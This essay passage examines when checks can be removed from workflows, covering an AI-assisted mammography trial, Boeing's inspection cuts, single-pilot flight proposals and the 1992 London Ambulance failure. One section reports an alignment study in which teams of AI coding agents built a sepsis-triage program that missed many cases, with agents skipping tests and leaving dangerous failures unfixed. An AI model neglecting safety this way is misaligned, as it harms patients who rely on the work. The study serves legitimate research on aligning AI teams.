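In the trial only 7.2 per cent of the images scored 10, and the software failed to score another 0.7 per cent. Radiologists therefore did about 107,900 first and second readings per 100,000 women. The researchers also counted two readings for each case discussed at a consensus meeting. These meetings dealt with 3.8 per cent of the women, adding 7,600 readings for a total of 115,500. Standard double reading took 207,500 readings counted the same way, so the number of readings fell by 44 per cent.

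The researchers did not measure the hours worked, and the radiologists may have spent longer on an image when they knew nobody else would read it, which would reduce the saving. But the work did not simply move elsewhere, because the new workflow sent almost the same share of women to consensus meetings (3.8 per cent against 3.7) and recalled only slightly more of them (2.1 per cent against 1.9).

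### Counting the cancers

Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues (2025) report in *Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer detected in the Mammography Screening* that the new workflow found 338 cancers (6.4 per 1,000 women), while double reading found 262 (5.0 per 1,000). This was 29 per cent more (95 per cent interval 9 to 51), with almost the same number of false alarms (772, compared with 765 for double reading).

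Finding more cancers at screening is useful if fewer women fall ill afterwards, so the trial's main measure was the rate of interval cancers over about two years. Gommers, Hernström and colleagues (2026) report in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* that the rate was 1.55 per 1,000 women with the new workflow and 1.76 with double reading. The 12 per cent difference was not statistically significant, and the data are compatible with anything from 35 per cent fewer interval cancers to 18 per cent more. The researchers aimed to show that the new workflow was at most 20 per cent worse, and the result narrowly met that limit.

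Sensitivity is the share of cancers that a test catches. Nobody can count cancers that remain hidden, so the researchers used the interval cancers to stand for the ones that screening missed:

sensitivity = cancers found at screening ÷ (cancers found at screening + interval cancers)

ecancer's *AI-supported mammography screening results in fewer aggressive and advanced breast cancers* (2026) gives the counts. The new workflow's sensitivity was 338 ÷ (338 + 82), or 80.5 per cent. With double reading it was 262 ÷ (262 + 93), or 73.8 per cent. This difference was statistically significant.

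The improvement in sensitivity is less impressive than it looks. The new workflow's group had 420 known cancers and the double-reading group had 355, although randomisation should have given the two groups similar numbers. Chance may explain part of the gap. Some of the 65 extra cancers probably have undetected counterparts in the double-reading group that will come to light at the next screening. Others may be overdiagnosed, meaning they would never have harmed the woman. All of these extra cancers raise the sensitivity figure. If both groups had 93 interval cancers, sensitivity with the new workflow would still have been 78.4 per cent. About two-thirds of the improvement could therefore appear even if no woman were spared a later diagnosis.

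The types of cancer are more reassuring. Of the 76 extra cancers found at screening, 53 were invasive, most of them small. The new workflow found 16 triple-negative cancers, compared with six in the other group, but it did not find more low-grade in situ cancers, the kind most likely to be harmless. Its group also had fewer large interval cancers (38 compared with 48). If radiologists merely found the extra cancers earlier, the next round of screening should find fewer cancers in the new workflow's group than in the other. As Sánchez notes, none of the trial's published analyses measured overdiagnosis or deaths from breast cancer.

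### What caused the improvement

Radiologists in MASAI's AI-supported group got the sorting, risk scores, marks and an instruction about the highest-risk images, while the double-reading group got none of them. The trial can therefore show that the package worked, but not which part was responsible.

Taking the second radiologist away from 92 per cent of the images can hardly have increased the number of cancers found, so the sorting probably saved the work, and the scores and marks probably helped radiologists find the extra cancers. If so, two radiologists who both had the marks might find even more, though with no saving in labour. A trial with four groups, in which researchers switched the sorting and the marks on and off separately, would test this.

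Comparing MASAI with the other studies does not settle it either:

| Study | What the AI did | Radiologists per woman before consensus | Cancers per 1,000 without AI | Cancers per 1,000 with AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI-STREAM, South Korea | Aided a single reader | 1 | 5.0 | 5.7 |
| ScreenTrustCAD, Sweden | Replaced one of two readers | 2, then 1 | 4.5 | 4.7 |
| Lehnen and colleagues, Germany | Acted as a third reader | 2 | 6.8 | 7.5 |
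| MASAI, Sweden | Sorted the images and marked suspicious spots | 2, then about 1.1 | 5.0 | 6.4 |

The table is not a reliable ranking of redesign against the other approaches, because the studies used different software and screened women of different ages, and the German radiologists recalled more than twice as large a share of women as the radiologists in MASAI's double-reading group. Ciurescu and colleagues pooled three randomised or paired trials and got a detection ratio of 1.13, with an interval from 0.83 to 1.55, which is too wide to rule out a loss in detection.

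The standard of comparison also differed. In Stockholm, the two radiologists read without knowing each other's decisions, while in MASAI's double-reading group, the second radiologist could see the first one's decision. This made the second reading less independent, and so perhaps easier to improve on.

The results also come from one version of the software. *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model for screen-reading*, a Norwegian study published in January 2026, compared MASAI's version, 1.7, with version 2.1. Version 2.1 gave its top score to 93.5 per cent of the cancers that screening had found, compared with 87.1 per cent for version 1.7. Both versions gave the top score to about 45 per cent of interval cancers. The newer version would probably sort images at least as well, but it would also send a different set of women to a single reader, which MASAI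 did not test.

### Screening outside trials

CAD's history is a reason to look at ordinary clinics too. The largest study of them, PRAIM, followed 461,818 women at 12 German sites between July 2021 and February 2023 (Eisemann, Bunk and colleagues, 2025, *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening*). Two radiologists still read every image, and each chose for each image whether to use a viewer with AI. The viewer labelled clearly normal images. If a radiologist judged an image normal that the AI had rated highly suspicious, the viewer also showed an alert prompting a second look.

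Radiologists found 6.7 cancers per 1,000 women when at least one of the two used the AI viewer, and 5.7 when neither did. Recalls were about the same, at 37.4 and 38.3 per 1,000. Radiologists saw 2,233 of the viewer's alerts and accepted 1,077, which led to 204 cancer diagnoses. The other radiologist would have caught some of these cancers anyway.

These rates are statistically adjusted. Before the adjustment, the AI group's detection rate was 6.4 per 1,000 women against 6.0, and its recall rate was 44.5 against 38.4. Because the radiologists decided when to use the AI, the two groups contained different mixes of images and readers, and Eisemann and colleagues corrected for both. The correction is reasonable, but it changed the AI group's result from six more recalls per 1,000 women to one fewer. Vara, which makes the software, also took part in the study. About 0.6 of the one extra cancer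 detected per 1,000 women was in situ, a less encouraging pattern than MASAI's and uncomfortably similar to CAD's.

Programmes are adopting AI all the same. Wang, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Over-detection and over-surveillance in breast screening*, describe a Danish programme where detection rose from 7.0 to 8.2 cancers per 1,000 women, the reading workload fell by a third, and there were fewer false alarms. The Danish study compared different periods, so other changes may have contributed. According to Bertolaccini and colleagues, Italian guidelines now suggest using AI to sort mammograms into single and double reading.

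### Whether MASAI supports Hammer

The reasoning behind MASAI is much like Hammer's. "Two radiologists must read every mammogram" is the sort of rule he wanted managers to question, and new technology had weakened one of the reasons for it. Among the first 80,000 women, the images with the top score were 7 per cent of the new workflow's total but contained 85 per cent of the cancers that screening found. Radiologists found one cancer for every 14 women with that score, and one for every 5,000 women who scored between 1 and 7. They could therefore do second readings where they were likely to find cancer.

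MASAI also suggests that redesigning a sound process can sometimes achieve more than speeding it up. Double reading worked reasonably well before the trial, but the same people, organised differently, found more cancers with 44 per cent less reading. If the programme had only shown the AI's marks to both radiologists, the reading load would not have fallen.

But the designers kept most of the old workflow, including the consensus meeting, two radiologists for the riskiest images and at least one radiologist for every mammogram. Hammer advised making an all-or-nothing change, but half the women stayed with the old workflow, which allowed a fair comparison. After 80,000 women, the researchers checked that detection had not fallen to 3 per 1,000, the level at which they could have halted the trial. The final results came out three years after the last woman had joined, a pace that would have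 been too slow for a company racing its competitors.

Someone who takes Hammer literally might call MASAI too cautious. In the Stockholm study, AI alone found 246 cancers against 250 for two radiologists and nearly halved the recalls. Eisemann and colleagues calculated that if nobody in Germany had read the images that the AI labelled normal, more than half the images would have needed no radiologist, and detection would still have been 16.7 per cent higher than without AI. But these figures are calculations about women whose mammograms radiologists did read. In PRAIM's AI group, the radiologists found 20 cancers among the images that the AI had labelled normal, and these would have been missed at that screening if nobody had read those images.

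Jessie Gommers, the first author of MASAI's final analysis, said in comments published by ecancer that the study "does not support replacing healthcare professionals with AI". She is right, because the trial always kept a radiologist and so did not test whether a programme can do without one.

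## Designing the new workflow and deciding which checks can go

MASAI's designers removed the second radiologist from 92 per cent of the images and could then compare the number of cancers found in the two trial groups. Few teams can test a new process on 100,000 people before committing to it, so they rely more on general rules for good processes, such as Hammer's seven principles. Hammer drew these from companies where a mistake cost money, and some of the principles suit a hospital or an aircraft factory better than others.

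| Hammer's principle | Does it hold where errors can kill? | What has to change |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Organise around outcomes, so that one person performs all the steps | For responsibility, but not for the work itself | One person answers for the result, and someone else checks it |
| 2. Have the people who use the output perform the process | For simple, low-risk work | Specialists keep any work whose faults the user can't see |
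| 3. Have the people who produce information process it | Yes, if they compare it with someone else's record | Nobody confirms their own figures |
| 4. Treat scattered resources as though they were in one place | Mostly | Each site can carry on alone if the shared system fails |
| 5. Link parallel activities while they are under way | For work, but not for checks | Checkers finish before they see each other's findings |
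| 6. Put the decision where people do the work, and build control into the process | The first half holds, the second only if the control is independent | The control must be able to stop work that the worker believes is good |
| 7. Capture information once, at its source | For most information | Staff capture a few critical items twice, separately |

### The principles that need smaller changes

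Hammer wanted one person to perform every step because hand-offs leave nobody accountable for the whole process. A patient treated by four specialists can suffer for this reason. But if one nurse orders, prepares and gives a drug after misreading the patient's weight, nobody else is there to catch the mistake. The hospital needs one person to be accountable for the result and others to check the steps.

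Hammer limited the idea that the people who use the output should do the work. The manufacturer that let its departments buy sundries by credit card, about 35 per cent of orders, kept its purchasing department for raw materials and capital equipment, where the old system worked well. A ward can likewise order its own gloves, but it shouldn't dilute its own vincristine, because the nurse who hangs the bag can't see whether the concentration is right.

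Ford's receiving clerk both produced and processed information about a delivery. This was safe because the clerk compared the goods with an order that someone in purchasing had entered, so two people's information had to agree. Hammer lists quality assurance, alongside accounts payable, as a department that merely analyses information that others produce. That describes an aircraft inspector poorly, because the inspector examines the part directly.

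At Hewlett-Packard, more than 50 manufacturing units kept their own purchasing departments but used one shared database of supplier records. Hammer credits this arrangement with halving lead times. A group of hospitals could gain as much from a shared table of dose limits, but a wrong entry would reach every hospital at once, and an outage would leave them all without the table.

Hammer's examples of unlinked work also have medical equivalents. He describes a bank whose units might each lend a customer the full $10 million limit because none knew about the others' loans. Two clinics that each prescribe a blood thinner to the same patient make the same mistake. Checks are different, because they lose their value if one checker influences another. When the British breast-screening readers could see the AI's prompts, they found fewer of the cancers it had missed.

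Staff at one insurance company entered some items into as many as five computer systems. Connecting the systems got rid of the retyping and, as Hammer notes with approval, the checking that went with it. But if a hospital records a patient's weight once and gets it wrong, every later dose calculation will use the wrong weight, and staff will have no second figure to compare it with. The officers of the *Royal Majesty* had the same problem when they plotted positions from the same receiver that was already giving the autopilot wrong positions. Staff need to record most information only once, but a nurse should weigh the patient again before giving a drug with a narrow margin for error.

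### Control by the person who did the work

Hammer's sixth principle contains two ideas. The first is to move decisions to the people who do the work, which is often good for safety because the nurse at the bedside can see that a patient looks worse than the notes suggest. The second is that the process could then control itself, which Hammer thought would make many supervisors and auditors unnecessary.

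Hammer thought organisations separated doing from checking because they assumed that workers had no time or inclination to monitor their own work and lacked the knowledge to do it. He believed databases, expert systems and a better-educated workforce had made that assumption obsolete. But he left out another reason to separate them. A capable, willing mechanic who has misread a drawing will probably misread it again when checking the job. In the formula for two checks missing the same error, the correlation would then be close to 1, so the second check would add almost nothing.

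Hammer also never defines a built-in control. At Ford, the computer would not prepare a cheque unless the delivery matched an order, whatever the clerk thought. But an organisation could also claim to have built in control by asking workers to confirm that they did the job properly. Only the first kind of control can stop a mistake that the worker hasn't noticed. Boeing's attempt to reduce its inspections had elements of both.

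### Boeing's plan

In January 2019 Gates reported in *Boeing revamps quality control* that Boeing had told its machinists' union it would eliminate thousands of quality checks. Boeing then had just over 3,000 quality inspectors in the Puget Sound region, around Seattle, who signed off each of the tens of thousands of jobs that go into assembling an airliner. It planned to cut about 450 inspector positions that year and possibly as many again in 2020.

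The vice president of quality, Ernesto Gonzalez-Beltran, had spent more than 32 years in the car industry, much of it at Ford. He wanted mechanics to do each job right the first time, with tools that made this easier. At the joint between a 787's wing and body, a mechanic used to push gauges into the gaps by trial and error and write each measurement in a ledger. Now the mechanic slid in an electronic ribbon that measured the gap at each of 120 bolts and sent the measurements to the shop that made shims to fill the gaps. This halved the work, and the mechanic's manager said they hardly ever reordered a shim. A digital wrench signalled when a nut was tight enough and tracked whether the mechanic had tightened every one. Engineers also redesigned some electrical connectors so that nobody could join the wrong wires.

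The connector is the best of these controls because it makes the mistake physically impossible. The wrench is nearly as good, provided it measures correctly. The ribbon produces an accurate record, but the record and the work depend on the same instrument, so a faulty ribbon would lead to the wrong shim and a measurement that appeared to justify it.

Even with the ribbon, Boeing's inspectors went on checking every aircraft until the company's data showed few defects, then moved to periodic checks. Gonzalez-Beltran wanted to use sampling much more widely, with inspectors checking "once every 100 parts or every 1,000 parts".

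He argued that inspections were "at best 87 percent effective" at finding defects, and that mechanics had come to depend on a second person. Boeing also said it would remove checks only from stable processes, meaning those with few defects, and would always inspect critical safety operations. Its figures showed 20 per cent fewer defects per aircraft in 2018 than in 2017. Internal talking points for managers added that if mechanics verified their own work, "wait time is eliminated". This resembles Hammer's argument, since an aircraft waiting for an inspector is much like an insurance file waiting for a clerk.

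The union had jobs to protect, but it also had a serious objection to the data. It accused Boeing of "essentially masking defects" by pressing inspectors to have faults fixed without recording them, then using the lower count to justify removing inspections. The FAA had substantiated part of this in December 2018, finding that employees had reworked some wire bundles without a written record after inspectors had given final acceptance. Gonzalez-Beltran called such cases isolated. An inspector also told Gates that many experienced mechanics had left and that their young replacements were more complacent.

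Five years later an FAA audit found evidence for both sides. The Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations describes it in *New Details of Boeing’s Safety Failures and Pressure to Prioritize Profits* (2024). One mechanic, unable to take a measurement, marked the job complete because it "gets checked at the final door check", which is the sort of reliance on later checks that Gonzalez-Beltran had complained about. Another had measured a gap for at least three years with a piece of ruler from his wallet. An inspector had seen him do it, but the practice had continued.

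### The FAA's letters

The FAA had begun objecting to the plan before it became public. The Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations' *Preliminary Information from the Subcommittee’s Inquiry into Boeing’s Safety and Quality Practices* (2024) sets out the correspondence. The subcommittee's majority staff wrote it and drew partly on whistleblowers, but its account of the letters comes from the documents themselves.

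In 2016 the FAA objected to a Boeing policy that let manufacturing technicians accept certain tests of an aircraft's functions, though they lacked the authority. Boeing blamed unclear wording and promised to correct it. In November 2017 the FAA sent Gonzalez-Beltran three more letters. In one, it objected that Boeing was replacing inspections, in which someone physically examines the aircraft, with "verifications", which demonstrate compliance indirectly through data and analytical tools. The FAA called this "not acceptable". In another, it objected that approved procedures were being bypassed through lower-level documents, which Boeing could change without the FAA's approval. In January 2018 Boeing promised to revise them.

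A year later Gonzalez-Beltran told Gates that the FAA "endorse and understand" the changes. An FAA spokesman said at the time that the inspection requirements had not changed, only the methods Boeing used to meet them. Boeing later called the programme Verification Optimization.

In May 2021 the FAA wrote again, finding that Boeing had given inspection authority to manufacturing staff who lacked the right training or certification. It also ruled that the quality department could not accept a functional test by reading the documents, because someone who hadn't witnessed the test could not verify the information collected. And it found no process describing how Boeing decided that removing a mandatory inspection was justified.

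That last finding is the most useful for anyone redesigning a workflow. Boeing had data, tools and a plausible argument, but according to the FAA it had no agreed way to use them to make a decision about a particular inspection. Elizabeth Lund, who later ran quality for Boeing's airliner business, told accident investigators that the company was undoing much of the programme and that she didn't think it had "looked at all the risks".

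The FAA told the subcommittee that Boeing had since corrected the faults. Boeing's quality department must now carry out a risk assessment before it assigns an inspection to manufacturing staff, and someone else must approve the result. The FAA still allows staff who make parts and sub-assemblies at some Boeing sites to inspect their own work. It acknowledged that this looked like an inherent conflict of interest, but said it could work with the right controls on training and surveillance.

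### How good the tools had to be

Boeing's figure of 87 per cent makes it possible to work out how much the tools had to improve the work. Let *D* be the number of defects that mechanics make per 1,000 jobs, *s* the share of jobs that inspectors check and *e* the share of defects they find when they check. The number that gets past inspection is

*D* × (1 − *s*·*e*)

Suppose *D* is 20, which is an illustration and not a Boeing figure.

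| Arrangement | Defects made per 1,000 jobs | Defects that inspectors find | Defects let through |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inspect every job | 20 | 17.4 | 2.6 |
| Inspect 1 in 100 | 20 | 0.2 | 19.8 |
| Inspect 1 in 1,000 | 20 | 0.02 | 20.0 |
| Inspect 1 in 100, tools cut defects by 20% | 16 | 0.1 | 15.9 |
| Inspect 1 in 100, tools cut defects by 87% | 2.6 | 0.02 | 2.6 |

If Boeing changed only the share of jobs inspected, between seven and eight times as many defects would get through. To break even, whatever the value of *D*, the tools have to prevent about the same share of defects as the inspectors used to find, which here is 87 per cent. Gonzalez-Beltran offered the 87 per cent figure as a criticism of inspection, but the better inspectors are, the harder they are to replace. If they really found only half of the defects, the tools would have to prevent only half.

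Boeing's reported 20 per cent is far below 87 per cent, but the two can't be compared directly. The 20 per cent is the fall in recorded defects per aircraft across its jet programmes, while the plan was to remove inspections only from jobs with few defects, some of which had new tools. The ribbon may well have prevented 87 per cent of the errors in its own job. However, recorded defects also fall when inspectors record fewer of them, as the union said was happening. Later checks on the assembly line would also have caught some of the defects that got through.

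Boeing could have tested whether each type of job still needed inspection without much expense. To show that a new tool leaves no more than about 2.6 defects per 1,000 jobs, inspectors would check every job for a while. Since they find 87 per cent of defects, the rate they record would have to be below about 2.3 per 1,000. By the rule of three, about 1,300 jobs in a row without a recorded defect would be enough to show this. A factory can do that many jobs of a common type in weeks. The union's president, Jon Holden, asked for something similar when he said Boeing should remove inspections only after extensive studies had proved that defects were extremely low.

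Sampling measures how good the work is but, unlike full inspection, catches hardly any individual mistakes. In *Citing audit, Boeing quality inspectors question job cuts*, Gates reports that auditors watched 1,200 of about 60,000 jobs on three older aircraft types in the last three months of 2018. In these jobs, mechanics connected components electrically so that static or a lightning strike could pass safely through the airframe. The mechanics did 93 per cent of the watched jobs correctly, below the required 95 per cent.

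A shortfall of two points is unlikely to be due to chance in a sample of that size, so the audit did what Boeing's spokesman said it was designed to do. Inspectors went back to checking every such job until ten aircraft in a row met the standard. For the 747, built at a rate of one every 40 working days, that meant at least 400 working days. But if the sample was representative, mechanics had done about 4,200 of the 60,000 jobs wrongly, and the auditors had seen only about 84 of them. Boeing relied on later checks to find the rest.

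Sampling also delays the discovery of a faulty tool. If a wrench began to under-tighten every nut and inspectors checked one in 100 with the same 87 per cent success rate, they would first detect a bad nut after about 115 nuts on average. If they checked one in 1,000, it would take about 1,150.

### The door plug and the inspections Boeing added

On 5 January 2024 a door plug, a panel that fills an unused exit, blew off an Alaska Airlines 737 MAX in flight. The accident had a separate cause from the inspection cuts. Mechanics at Boeing's factory in Renton had opened the plug so that workers could repair faults from the supplier's factory in Wichita, and closed it again without the bolts that hold it in place. Nobody had documented opening it, and an inspector can't sign off a job that isn't on record, so the accident doesn't prove that the 2019 plan was wrong.

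Boeing responded by adding inspections. In five weeks, it and its supplier Spirit AeroSystems set up a checkpoint in Wichita where teams could examine seven fuselages at once. Rosenblatt, in *Boeing expects more changes at supplier Spirit Aero as merger approaches*, reports that Doug Ackerman, who became the airliner business's vice president of quality in December 2024, would eventually like to remove it. He wants inspectors to look at the work while mechanics are doing it, so that they find defects soon after they occur. He will drop the final check only when the data show that the earlier ones have made it unnecessary.

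This builds control into the process better than Boeing's first attempt did. It targets the same waste, the delay between doing a job and learning that it was wrong, but keeps the inspectors.

Boeing's records remain a weak point. *FAA Orders 787 Inspections Over Missing Boeing Records* (Ryan, November 2026) reports that missing records of production checks had raised concerns about lightning igniting fuel tanks on the 787. The FAA has nonetheless regained some confidence in Boeing. *FAA Allows Boeing To Resume New Aircraft Certifications* (Walsh, 2026) reports that the agency spent eight months reviewing the company's production and quality systems, then let it certify its own new 737 MAXs and 787s as airworthy again. The US transport department's inspector general is now examining whether the FAA supervises manufacturers well enough, according to *US-Verkehrsministerium lässt FAA-Aufsicht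 über Boeing untersuchen* (airliners.de).

### One pilot awake

Aircraft makers have also proposed removing a check in the cockpit. On long flights, one pilot would fly the cruise alone for 120 to 150 minutes at a time while the other slept, so airlines could carry fewer pilots. European rules currently let one pilot nap in the seat, but for no more than 45 minutes.

In *Final Report on Risk Assessment for eMCOs and SiPOs*, Rutten, Zon and Roelen (2025) assessed the proposal on behalf of the European Union's aviation safety agency. They drew on a large survey of pilots, interviews with industry and two simulator experiments, then compared one pilot with two across the events that could happen during the cruise, such as a fuel leak or a sick passenger.

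In many of these events, the single pilot lacked a cross-check. In the simulator, one pilot dealing with a medical emergency chose the wrong diversion airport, and the mistake lasted until the resting pilot came back and the two went through the decision together. Rutten and colleagues thought that aircraft systems could check some predictable tasks, but that current technology could not check every decision. They also thought that pilots who check themselves are obviously at risk of error.

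The second pilot also does things that nobody would list as inspection, such as watching the other pilot for signs of illness. A 1971 study found that pilots took between 30 seconds and four minutes to notice a colleague's simulated subtle incapacitation, and Rutten and colleagues found no single instrument that could detect every form of it. Cabin crew could look in every 15 minutes, but a pilot could be unconscious for most of the time between visits, and many cargo flights have no cabin crew. In the simulator, 80 per cent of the crews reported high fatigue during the solo stretch, and several pilots thought they had briefly fallen asleep.

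Waking the colleague is a slow remedy. Sleep can impair judgement for up to 35 minutes after waking, but a pilot at 35,000 feet has perhaps 15 to 30 seconds to put on an oxygen mask after a sudden loss of cabin pressure.

Some results favoured the manufacturers. Pilots rated their workload in normal cruise as comfortable, and crews who had just ended a solo stretch handled an engine fire as well as other crews, though the resting pilot was already awake and in the cockpit when the fire began. The experiments were small, and the manufacturers had not given the researchers details of the systems they planned. EASA, which commissioned the work, concluded that the researchers could not sufficiently demonstrate that one pilot was as safe as two with the current cockpit design. A future design might still make that possible.

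EASA's next step is to try the new technology in cockpits that still have two pilots, and to consider smaller crews only if it proves beneficial there. The new control therefore has to be shown to work while the old one is still in place. The pilots' federation IFALPA goes further and argues that automation can add to the safety of two pilots but cannot make up for the loss of one. Its members' jobs are at stake, as the machinists' were, but EASA's sequence does not depend on accepting the federation's view.

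### Checks in a workflow run by AI

Boeing's wrench measured one quantity, and an engineer could test whether it did so correctly, whereas AI agents make judgements and may also decide which steps to take. In *Agentic Business Process Management Systems*, Dumas, Milani and Chapela-Campa (2026) describe software in which agents choose the course of a process as it runs, within limits that managers set. They see it as a limitation of fixed-rule systems that they may stop and ask for help when they meet a case nobody foresaw, but a hospital would often want a system to do that.

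Experiments suggest that having one agent review another's work is less reliable than it sounds, though a team designing a workflow for such agents will probably consider it. Shen, Zhu and colleagues (2026) found in *AI Organizations can be more effective but less aligned than individual agents* that teams of agents could behave less ethically than a single agent. Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues (2026) then investigated why this happens and how to prevent it in *Aligning AI Teams*.

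In one of their tasks, agents had to build a program to decide which intensive care patients to treat for sepsis, using synthetic records. The program was supposed to catch at least 95 per cent of sepsis cases and keep the average cost to $1,000 a patient or less. Each patient cost $4,000 to treat or $500 to discharge, and 28 of the 100 test patients had sepsis. Treating the 27 needed to reach 95 per cent would bring the average to at least $1,445, so the agents had to miss either the sepsis target or the cost limit.

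The study compared a single agent doing the whole task with a manager agent that divided it among eight coding agents running on the same model. With Claude Mythos Preview, the most capable model in the study, the share of sepsis cases caught by the team's program was 59 percentage points lower than the share caught by the single agent's. The gap was about 35 points with two other models and 1 to 5 points with the remaining two.

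Srinivasan and colleagues attribute much of the gap to diffusion of responsibility, the psychological term for a bystander being less likely to help when others are present. Agents with one module each were less likely to run the finished program on real data, so they found its dangerous failures less often, and they were less likely to fix the ones they found. In a statistical analysis, these behaviours accounted for 84 per cent of the gap. However, another AI model had classified the behaviours from transcripts, and this kind of analysis can't rule out other causes.

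The best results came from making one agent the safety lead, responsible for the whole program and free to change any part of it, and having the manager write down the safety requirements before dividing the work. Adding reviewers did not reliably help, even when they were told to look for safety problems in the whole system. Neither did telling every coder that it was personally responsible for safety.

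The study used only Anthropic's models, and on a second task, a news recommender, the gap was smaller and diffusion of responsibility explained it less well. It is still the closest experimental evidence there is on how Hammer's first principle applies to AI, and it supports his point that someone has to be accountable for the whole when the work is divided.

In a hospital, that someone should be a named person, because an agent can't answer to a patient's family or a regulator. But naming a person is not enough. RAND's *Your New Teammate Is a Machine. Are You Ready?* (2025) recalls that a self-driving Uber car killed a person with a bike in 2018, after it failed to identify them and didn't brake. After five years of argument about who was at fault, the safety driver pleaded guilty to endangerment. If the hospital makes the pharmacist on shift responsible for 285 prescriptions that the software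 approved and nobody read, it will have someone to blame but won't be any safer. The responsible person should be a senior pharmacist with time to look at the results and authority to switch the software off without asking anyone.

The hospital should also separate doing work from accepting it. An agent that proposes a change of dose shouldn't approve it, and whoever does should look at the patient's test results, not just the agent's summary. The FAA required the same of Boeing when it refused to let the company's quality department accept a test by reviewing its paperwork. Ordinary software with fixed rules should then hold the drug back until the change is approved, as Ford's computer held back the cheque, so that an agent that chooses its own steps can't skip the approval.

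The check should not depend on the same model as the work. Two agents that run on one model are likely to misread the same ambiguous note, and an update to that model can suddenly change both. Srinivasan and colleagues did not test teams of mixed models, so this rule rests on the arithmetic of shared misses and on the breast-screening results. Buying the second model from another company may not be enough, since developers train on much of the same material. The hospital has to count how often the two agents miss the same error, as it did with the software and the pharmacists. For some errors, a table of maximum doses, which needs no AI, may be a more independent check than a second model.

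With these checks in place, the hospital can decide whether pharmacists still need to read the routine prescriptions. The pharmacists in the earlier example were as effective as Boeing's inspectors at their best. They missed 13 per cent of dangerous errors, so whatever replaces their reading has to stop at least 87 per cent of the dangerous errors that now reach them. The hospital should work this out separately for each dangerous kind of error.

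## Introducing the new workflow all at once or in stages

Once the hospital has settled its design, it could switch everyone over at once or in stages.

Hammer wrote that companies could not reengineer in small and cautious steps. He treated how much of a process to redesign and how quickly to introduce the new one as a single decision. But a company can redesign a whole process and still introduce it one department at a time. Ford seems to have done something like this, since Hammer's figure for the fall in headcount covers only the places where the company had introduced the new process.

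### Reengineering's record

In *Reengineering the Corporation*, Hammer and Champy gave an "unscientific estimate" that 50 to 70 per cent of organisations that tried reengineering did not get the dramatic results they wanted. Critics use this figure against them more often than any other. According to StrategyU's *Do 70% of change initiatives really fail?*, Hammer complained two years later that people had distorted the estimate, and wrote that "There is no inherent success or failure rate for reengineering." In 2011 Mark Hughes of Brighton Business School examined five prominent sources for the claim that 70 per cent of organisational changes fail, and found no valid and reliable evidence for it.

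Nobody really knows how often reengineering failed, but people still cite the number, and the claim has grown in the retelling. Art Kleiner writes in strategy+business that studies in the early 1990s showed 70 per cent or more of reengineering projects had made things worse, but he doesn't name the studies. This is a much stronger claim than Hammer's, because a project that misses a dramatic target may still leave a company better off.

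Kleiner's explanation of the failures is more useful than the failure rate. About half the work of writing software is finding and removing errors. Hammer, who had taught computer science at MIT, sometimes said that companies should revisit their new processes and fix them. But he put far more emphasis on the change being all or nothing, and on it taking, in principle, less than a year. Managers who believed him left no time for corrections, and staff came under pressure to pretend that the errors weren't there. Davenport recalled that Pacific Bell announced 10,000 job cuts when its designers were nowhere near knowing how many people the new processes would need. A hospital that dismissed its pharmacists on the basis of a design alone would not know how many it needed either, and would have none left if the design failed.

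Hammer later told the *Wall Street Journal* that he had been "insufficiently appreciative of the human dimension". Heaton quotes this admission in *The Reengineering Is Coming* and responds with an argument from lean production, the approach developed at Toyota in which the people who do the work keep improving it in small steps. On this view, companies needed drastic change in the 1990s because their managers had neglected the work for years, while organisations that improve steadily never fall so far behind. Heaton expects many companies to repeat the cycle with AI and bring in consultants for a second round of reengineering within two to four years.

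Heaton leads an AI programme at the Lean Enterprise Institute, which promotes this approach, but the essay also cites some evidence against it. In a McKinsey survey, the companies that saw real gains from AI were three times as likely to have fundamentally redesigned their workflows. That is only a correlation, but it suggests that small improvements to the old process may not be enough. It doesn't show whether those companies introduced the new workflows all at once.

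### The London Ambulance Service, October 1992

London's ambulance service introduced a redesigned process in a single morning. In the South West Thames Regional Health Authority's *Report of the Inquiry Into The London Ambulance Service* (1993), three investigators led by the head of another ambulance service explain what happened.

Under the old process, a call-taker wrote the details of an emergency on a form and put it on a conveyor belt. A colleague at the other end looked for duplicates and passed the form to the allocator for one of three divisions of the city. The allocator picked an ambulance using paper records of where each vehicle was. A dispatcher then telephoned the ambulance station or had the crew called by radio. This was supposed to take no more than three minutes.

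In the new design, the call-taker's role was much like that of Mutual Benefit's case manager. In most cases the call-taker would handle the emergency alone, accepting the ambulance the computer proposed if it could arrive within 11 minutes. Allocators would handle the rest. No other emergency service in Britain had attempted such an extensive change, and those making similar changes made sure each stage worked before starting the next.

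Managers set a deadline of 8 January 1992. Most of the suppliers they met questioned it, but the managers told them it was not negotiable. The project group recorded in its minutes that such a project usually took about 18 months and that this one had six.

The service missed the date and so introduced the system in stages it had not planned. It began with computerised call-taking and printed the details for the allocators. Then it added vehicle tracking and terminals in the ambulances, to varying degrees in different divisions. These stages exposed many faults. For example, the software failed to identify every 53rd vehicle, and the suppliers did not fix that error until October. But nobody had decided which faults would halt the project. In March the service's systems manager recommended testing the communications under full load, but the investigators found no sign that anyone had acted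 on this. When the service switched to the complete system, 81 reported problems were still open, including two classed as causing severe service degradation.

At seven in the morning on 26 October, managers put the whole design into use. They rearranged the control room, dropped the paper records, merged the three divisions into one, separated the allocators from the radio operators and told staff to use only the ambulances the computer proposed. The software worked as it had in the previous weeks, but staff no longer had the paper records or the colleagues beside them that had helped them correct its mistakes.

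The computer needed accurate data on where every ambulance was and whether it was free. It often lacked this because of radio blind spots and because crews pressed the wrong button or took a different vehicle. As calls increased, it sent several ambulances to one patient, or a distant ambulance when a closer one was free. Each discrepancy produced a warning message. The messages accumulated and slowed the computer down, and unread ones scrolled off the top of the screen. Callers rang back to ask where their ambulance was, and the average wait for an answer peaked at around ten minutes. Yet the service carried fewer patients on each of those two days than on an average day that October. The press reported deaths, but the investigators noted that no coroner's court had attributed one to a late ambulance.

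On the afternoon of the second day, the control room went back to its earlier mix of computer and paper. Eight days later, in the early hours, the software crashed because a programmer had left in code that used up a little memory every time an ambulance went out. The backup computer did not take over, because nobody had tested it with the printers that the service had added as a stopgap. Staff switched entirely to paper, which did little harm because the night was quiet and they still knew how to work that way.

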